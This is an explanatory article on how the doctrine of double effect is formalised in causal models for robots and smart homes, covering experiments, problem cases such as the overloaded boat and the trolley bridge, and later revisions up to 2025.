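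At the start of the conversation, participants who tended towards utilitarian judgements were more certain of their view than those who tended towards deontological ones, which rest on duties and prohibitions. By the end, this difference had disappeared. Both groups included people who argued for lying and people who argued against it, so a participant's general moral outlook did not determine which side they took. The researchers conclude in the published abstract that social robots need more fine-grained representations of moral reasons.

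This result is useful to anyone who wants a robot to help people examine their own opinions, but it provides little evidence about whether double effect gives the right answer. The robot contradicted whatever the participant thought rather than defending one fixed verdict. Being contradicted and having to give reasons might also have evened out people's confidence, whatever principle the robot cited.

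Stellmach and Lindner's experiment bears more directly on condition 4. They showed 80 people a video in which IMMANUEL said it would push a man off a bridge to save five others from a trolley. This is the utilitarian choice, which double effect forbids. Sixty-six participants said they would not push him, and about three quarters judged the robot's choice morally wrong. This judgement was much the same whether the robot sounded confident or hesitated and said "hm".

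Most people's verdict therefore agreed with the principle, but possibly for a different reason. Earlier research had found that people also judge harm more severely when it involves physical contact, and pushing someone off a bridge involves both contact and using the person's death as a means. A case like the hacked vehicle, in which the agent kills someone as a means without touching them, would better test whether people share the reasoning behind condition 4.

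## Problem cases and later revisions, 2017 to 2025

### The overloaded boat

In another of the 2017 paper's cases, the definition permits what looks very much like killing someone as a means. An overloaded boat is about to sink with four people on board. If the crew throw the biggest man into the sea, he dies and the other three live. Otherwise all four drown. Lindner and colleagues use three equations, given here with readable names:

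```
sinks     := not throw
man_dies  := throw or sinks
three_die := sinks
```

The man's death counts as −1 and his survival as +1, while the deaths of the other three count as −3 and their survival as +3. The crew intend only that the three survive.

Lindner and colleagues conclude that double effect permits throwing the man overboard. They admit that this seems to violate condition 4, the ban on bad means, but argue that the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. If the crew had not thrown him, the boat would have sunk and he would have drowned anyway. They therefore do not count his death as a consequence of the action when applying the principle.

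Hardly anyone would deny that the crew caused his death, and broader tests of causation give the same result. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) treats the but-for test as a special case of a more general test, which allows some other variables to be held at their actual values. In the boat case, if one keeps *sinks* false, as it actually was, and removes the throw, the man lives, so the throw caused his death. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) removes both the actual cause and any cause that it pre-empted. If one removes both the throw and the sinking, the man again lives. Neither paper discusses the boat case, so these results are derived from the papers' tests.

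A better account of causation does not change the verdict, however. Counting the man's death lowers the total from 3 to 2, which is still positive. The action also meets condition 4 because his death does not save anyone in the model, a reason that Lindner and colleagues don't give. If one forces *man_dies* to be false while the crew still throw him overboard, the boat stays afloat and the three survive, because his weight is gone.

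### The problem of closeness

This defence seems to rely on a technicality. Philosophers call this difficulty the "problem of closeness", and it has no clear solution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, some harms are so close to the agent's means that it is hard to see them as mere side effects.

In a causal model, the answer depends on which events the modeller represents separately. Suppose one variable, *lost_overboard*, covers both the man's going into the sea and his death there:

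```
lost_overboard := throw
sinks          := not lost_overboard
three_die      := sinks
```

Switching off *lost_overboard* now sinks the boat. If *lost_overboard* has a utility of −1, a bad consequence causes a good one, so condition 4 forbids the throw.

The same method can reverse the verdict on pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. HERA's input file makes the survival of the five depend directly on his death. But a heavy body on the track stops the trolley whether or not the man survives the collision. A finer model would be:

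```
on_track := push
stopped  := on_track
man_dies := on_track
five_die := not stopped
```

If one forces *man_dies* to be false, the trolley still stops. With the earlier values and a neutral act of pushing, the total is 4 and the push meets all five conditions. The HERA papers do not include this derivation, but the result is a serious problem for the definition because the bridge case is a standard example of what double effect is supposed to forbid. A modeller could restore the prohibition by giving the collision a negative value, but the definition does not require this, so the verdict would depend on the modeller's choice.

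### Which dilemmas people find difficult

To explain why they included both the utilitarian and Pareto principles, Lindner and colleagues cited an experiment that also used the boat case. The experiment, reported in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017), compared the boat case with the trolley switch and with a case in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. In those two cases, acting kills someone who would otherwise live. The person who dies in the boat case would have died anyway, so both principles require the crew to act. The researchers predicted that people would find this decision easier.

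They recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw the cases in pairs and judged which decision was more difficult, assuming they should aim to save lives.

| Pair | Chose the first as harder | Chose the second as harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy / trolley | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy / boat | 38 | 22 |
| Trolley / boat | 44 | 16 |

Kuhnert and colleagues report both differences involving the boat as statistically significant. The trolley result is clear, but the pregnancy result is borderline, because an exact two-sided test on 38 and 22 gives a p-value of about 0.052, slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. Participants also used a slider to rate how much harder their chosen case was. Within each pair, these ratings did not differ significantly between people who chose one case and those who chose the other.

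The 2017 definition permits acting in both the trolley and boat cases, so the experiment does not test double effect. It does suggest that people care whether the victim would have died anyway. That may be why throwing the man off the boat seems less shocking than pushing a man off a bridge, although in both cases the plan requires the man's body but not his death.

### Doing nothing

The crew could also do nothing, and the 2017 paper is inconsistent about whether double effect allows this. Its table of verdicts lists refraining as "N/A" (not applicable) in every case. Lindner and colleagues explain that refraining has no direct consequences in their models, so applying the principle makes no sense. Yet a few paragraphs later they call it permissible to leave the trolley switch alone and to refrain from lying to Mr. Smith.

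Read literally, the formula forbids refraining. Condition 3 requires the agent to intend something good, but an agent can only intend consequences that its action influences, and refraining influences nothing. Condition 5 requires total utility above zero, but refraining has no consequences, so its total is zero. The bystander must therefore throw the trolley switch, the only permissible option. The care robot may neither lie to Mr. Smith nor refrain from lying.

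Counting the effects of omissions would not help, because both omissions would still be forbidden. When the bystander refrains, "not *throw*" is a but-for cause of the five deaths, so one could treat those deaths as consequences of refraining. The total would then be −5 + 1 = −4. Not lying would score −5, because Mr. Smith would remain unhealthy.

A more sensible approach is to use double effect only for actions that may cause harm, and to allow refraining by default. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018) reach a verdict of this kind in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*. Their poster repeats the five conditions and describes a home that could turn on a video game to keep a child quiet. They assume that the game is bad for the child, so double effect rules out turning it on, and they name refraining as the correct choice. But this default would also allow a robot to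 stand by while a child drowned in a pond, even if a rescue required no sacrifice, so some other principle would have to require the rescue.

### The value of survival

The trolley verdict also depends on the value assigned to the survival of the five. Lindner and colleagues give it a value of +5, in addition to the −5 for their deaths. One could instead give survival a value of 0, on the grounds that the five are already alive and gain nothing by staying alive. Throwing the switch would then fail condition 3, because the bystander would intend nothing of positive value. It would also fail condition 5, with a total value of −1.

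Kuhnert and colleagues mention this alternative and note that it does not change their findings. A utilitarian compares the options with each other, and −1 for throwing the switch is still better than −5 for refraining. The 2017 definition of double effect instead measures an action against a fixed zero, so the modeller has to decide whether preventing a death is a gain or just the absence of a loss.

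In their 2017 paper, Lindner and colleagues describe a method for robots that are unsure about values. The robot keeps several models, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities when it sees people praise or punish something. The paper's example is "Cake or Death", a puzzle by Stuart Armstrong in which a robot doesn't know whether it is right to bake a cake or to kill three people. The robot starts with four models, one for each combination of cakes and deaths being good or bad, and gives each a probability of 0.25.

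The robot assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something good as something that is not, and four times as likely to punish something bad as something that is not. It first sees someone praise a cake and then sees someone punish a killing. Its degree of belief that an action is permissible is the sum of the probabilities of the models in which the principle permits that action. Under double effect, this figure rises from 0.50 to 0.80 for baking and falls from 0.50 to 0.20 for killing. Lindner and colleagues set no limit below which the robot should rule an action out, and 0.20 is a worryingly high probability to give to killing three people being permissible.

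The same method could represent doubt about the value of survival. A robot that was 70% sure survival is worth +5 and 30% sure it is worth 0 would be 70% sure that throwing the trolley switch is permissible. The method covers only uncertainty about values, so it does not help a robot choose between a coarse and a fine model of the boat. Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes and intentions for future work.

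### The smart home that would not evacuate

A mistake about values and means caused a practical failure in Juno, the system that Dennis and colleagues built on HERA. They wanted a simulated smart home to evacuate its residents whenever there was a fire. With the double effect reasoner, it did not do so if it first had to turn on the lights. Dennis and Fisher did not publish a full account until 2024, partly because the authors of the 2021 paper on Juno could not agree on a solution. Their simplified model includes these equations:

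```
lights_on   := turn_lights_on
can_see     := lights_on or daylight
leave_house := evacuate and can_see
safe        := leave_house or not danger
```

Having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and safety has a value of +10. At night, people need the lights to see their way out, so if *lights_on* is false, nobody gets out and nobody is safe. The lights are therefore a bad means to a good result, and condition 4 forbids the evacuation even though the total value is 9. During the day, people can see without the lights, so the problem doesn't arise.

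The printed model also fails two conditions that Dennis and Fisher don't mention. It lists the lights being on as an intended consequence, so the home intends something bad. It lists people leaving the house as intended but not their safety, so the home intends nothing with a positive value. Dennis and Fisher argue that users could easily approve such a model without noticing that it would stop the home from evacuating people, and these two further failures in their own example support that argument.

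Changing the values to fit the context solves part of the problem. Dennis's (2021) slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, also assign −1 to people leaving the house, which makes leaving a second bad means to safety. In the paper from the same year, Dennis and colleagues set the value of leaving to 0 when there is a fire, so leaving is no longer a bad means. The value of the lights would also have to be set to 0. Dennis and colleagues tested their contexts only with utilitarian and Kantian reasoners. They used a model checker to prove that the home always tries to evacuate in a fire with those reasoners, but did not prove this for double effect.

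Dennis and Fisher have since moved towards a different solution, which treats the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on. The cost then belongs to a side effect, and condition 4 no longer blocks the evacuation. But the finer model of the bridge made the push permissible in the same way, by treating the man's death as a further effect of his being on the track. Anyone who accepts the electricity model but rejects the bridge model needs a reason. The obvious reason is that a death is a grave harm and an electricity bill is not, but condition 4 leaves no room for this distinction, unlike traditional double effect, which is mainly about grave harms.

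### Persons as means

Another response to the closeness problem is to ask whether the agent uses a person rather than a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Warren Quinn made such a proposal, singling out cases in which an agent deliberately involves the victims because their involvement serves its purpose. In 2018, Lindner and Bentzen formalised a related idea based on Immanuel Kant's rule that one should never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends.

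Their Kantian models replace utilities with a list of the people concerned and a record of whom each action and consequence affects, positively or negatively. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. On the narrower of two readings, an action treats someone as a means if something that affects them helps bring about a goal. The action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

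Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Nobody suffers, so the principle of double effect permits the gift. But Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness, and Alice's happiness is his means to it. He therefore uses Alice merely as a means, which the Kantian principle forbids. If he also wants Alice to be happy, the gift is permissible.

The Kantian principle can also be more lenient than the 2017 definition, which prohibits any bad means. It allows Bob to have his leg amputated to save his life, because he benefits from the goal. By the same reasoning, it would allow Winfield's robot to bump into a person to keep them out of a hole, but not to push one person into the hole to make another turn away.

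This approach handles the boat and the bridge better than condition 4 does. The crew affect the man by throwing him overboard, the throw saves the others, and he gains nothing from their survival. His death doesn't need a separate variable, as long as the modeller records that the throw affects him. Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss either case, but both verdicts follow from their definition.

The resulting rule is very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen point out that a taxi passenger must include the driver's earnings among the goals of the journey. On their broader reading, a person counts as a means if any direct consequence of the action affects them, which would forbid even throwing the switch in the trolley problem. The rule also permits walking past a drowning person, because doing so does not use that person as a means. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a requirement to choose, among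 the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people.

### Plans with several steps

Robots usually carry out a series of actions, and judging each one separately can be misleading. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended double effect to whole plans. *Felix Lindner Publications* also lists a 2020 journal version. The plan version keeps the five conditions with some changes. Every action in the plan must be good or neutral, and the total now covers everything true in the final state.

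The new ban on bad means applies only to the agent's own goals, so it would permit throwing the trolley switch in the organ donor case, which condition 4 forbids.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel look for the means by removing every possible selection of an effect's occurrences, because switching off one variable is no longer enough. If a robot turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object, either source lights the room without the other, so both have to be removed. But removing every occurrence can also give the wrong answer. If a robot presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while removing only one changes it. If thirty actions produced the same harm, there would be more than a billion selections to test.

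Checking a plan against double effect has been proved to be co-NP-complete. A harm counts as a means if removing some set of its occurrences makes the plan miss its goal. A computer can quickly verify one such set, but to approve a plan it has to rule out all of them, and no known method can do this quickly for every plan. The difficulty comes from the ban on bad means, since the other conditions are easy to check. A utilitarian check is harder still in theory, because it has to consider every state that the robot could have reached.

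The definition also misses harms that no longer exist when the plan ends. The care robot could lie to Mr. Smith, wait until he was healthy and then tell him the truth. His false belief would be gone by the end, so if lying is neutral in itself, the plan would pass. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel don't give this example, but they describe a remedy for a similar problem with another principle. The modeller can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true afterwards.

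### A common decision rule

All these versions use double effect as a set of tests, and an action that fails any of them is forbidden. Rothfus (2025), in *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, also represents trolley problems with structural causal models, but treats consequentialism and theories inspired by double effect as applying the same decision rule to different inputs.

This could mean, for example, that the agent chooses the option with the highest total, though this rule is not taken from Rothfus. A consequentialist enters every outcome at its ordinary value, while a supporter of double effect multiplies any harm that serves as a means by ten. With the 2017 values, throwing the trolley switch still scores 4, against −4 for refraining. Pushing the man off the bridge scores −10 + 5 = −5, which is worse than −4, so the agent should not push him. If safety is worth 50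 points, as in one of Dennis and colleagues' examples, the smart home evacuates with a score of 40. Refraining is scored like any other option, so it no longer needs special treatment.

The rule has no absolute prohibitions, and would allow the lie to Mr. Smith if his health were worth 500. Its results also depend on the multiplier. If the multiplier were eight instead of ten, pushing the man would score −3 and the agent would have to push him. The modeller would still have to decide whether the man's death was a means.
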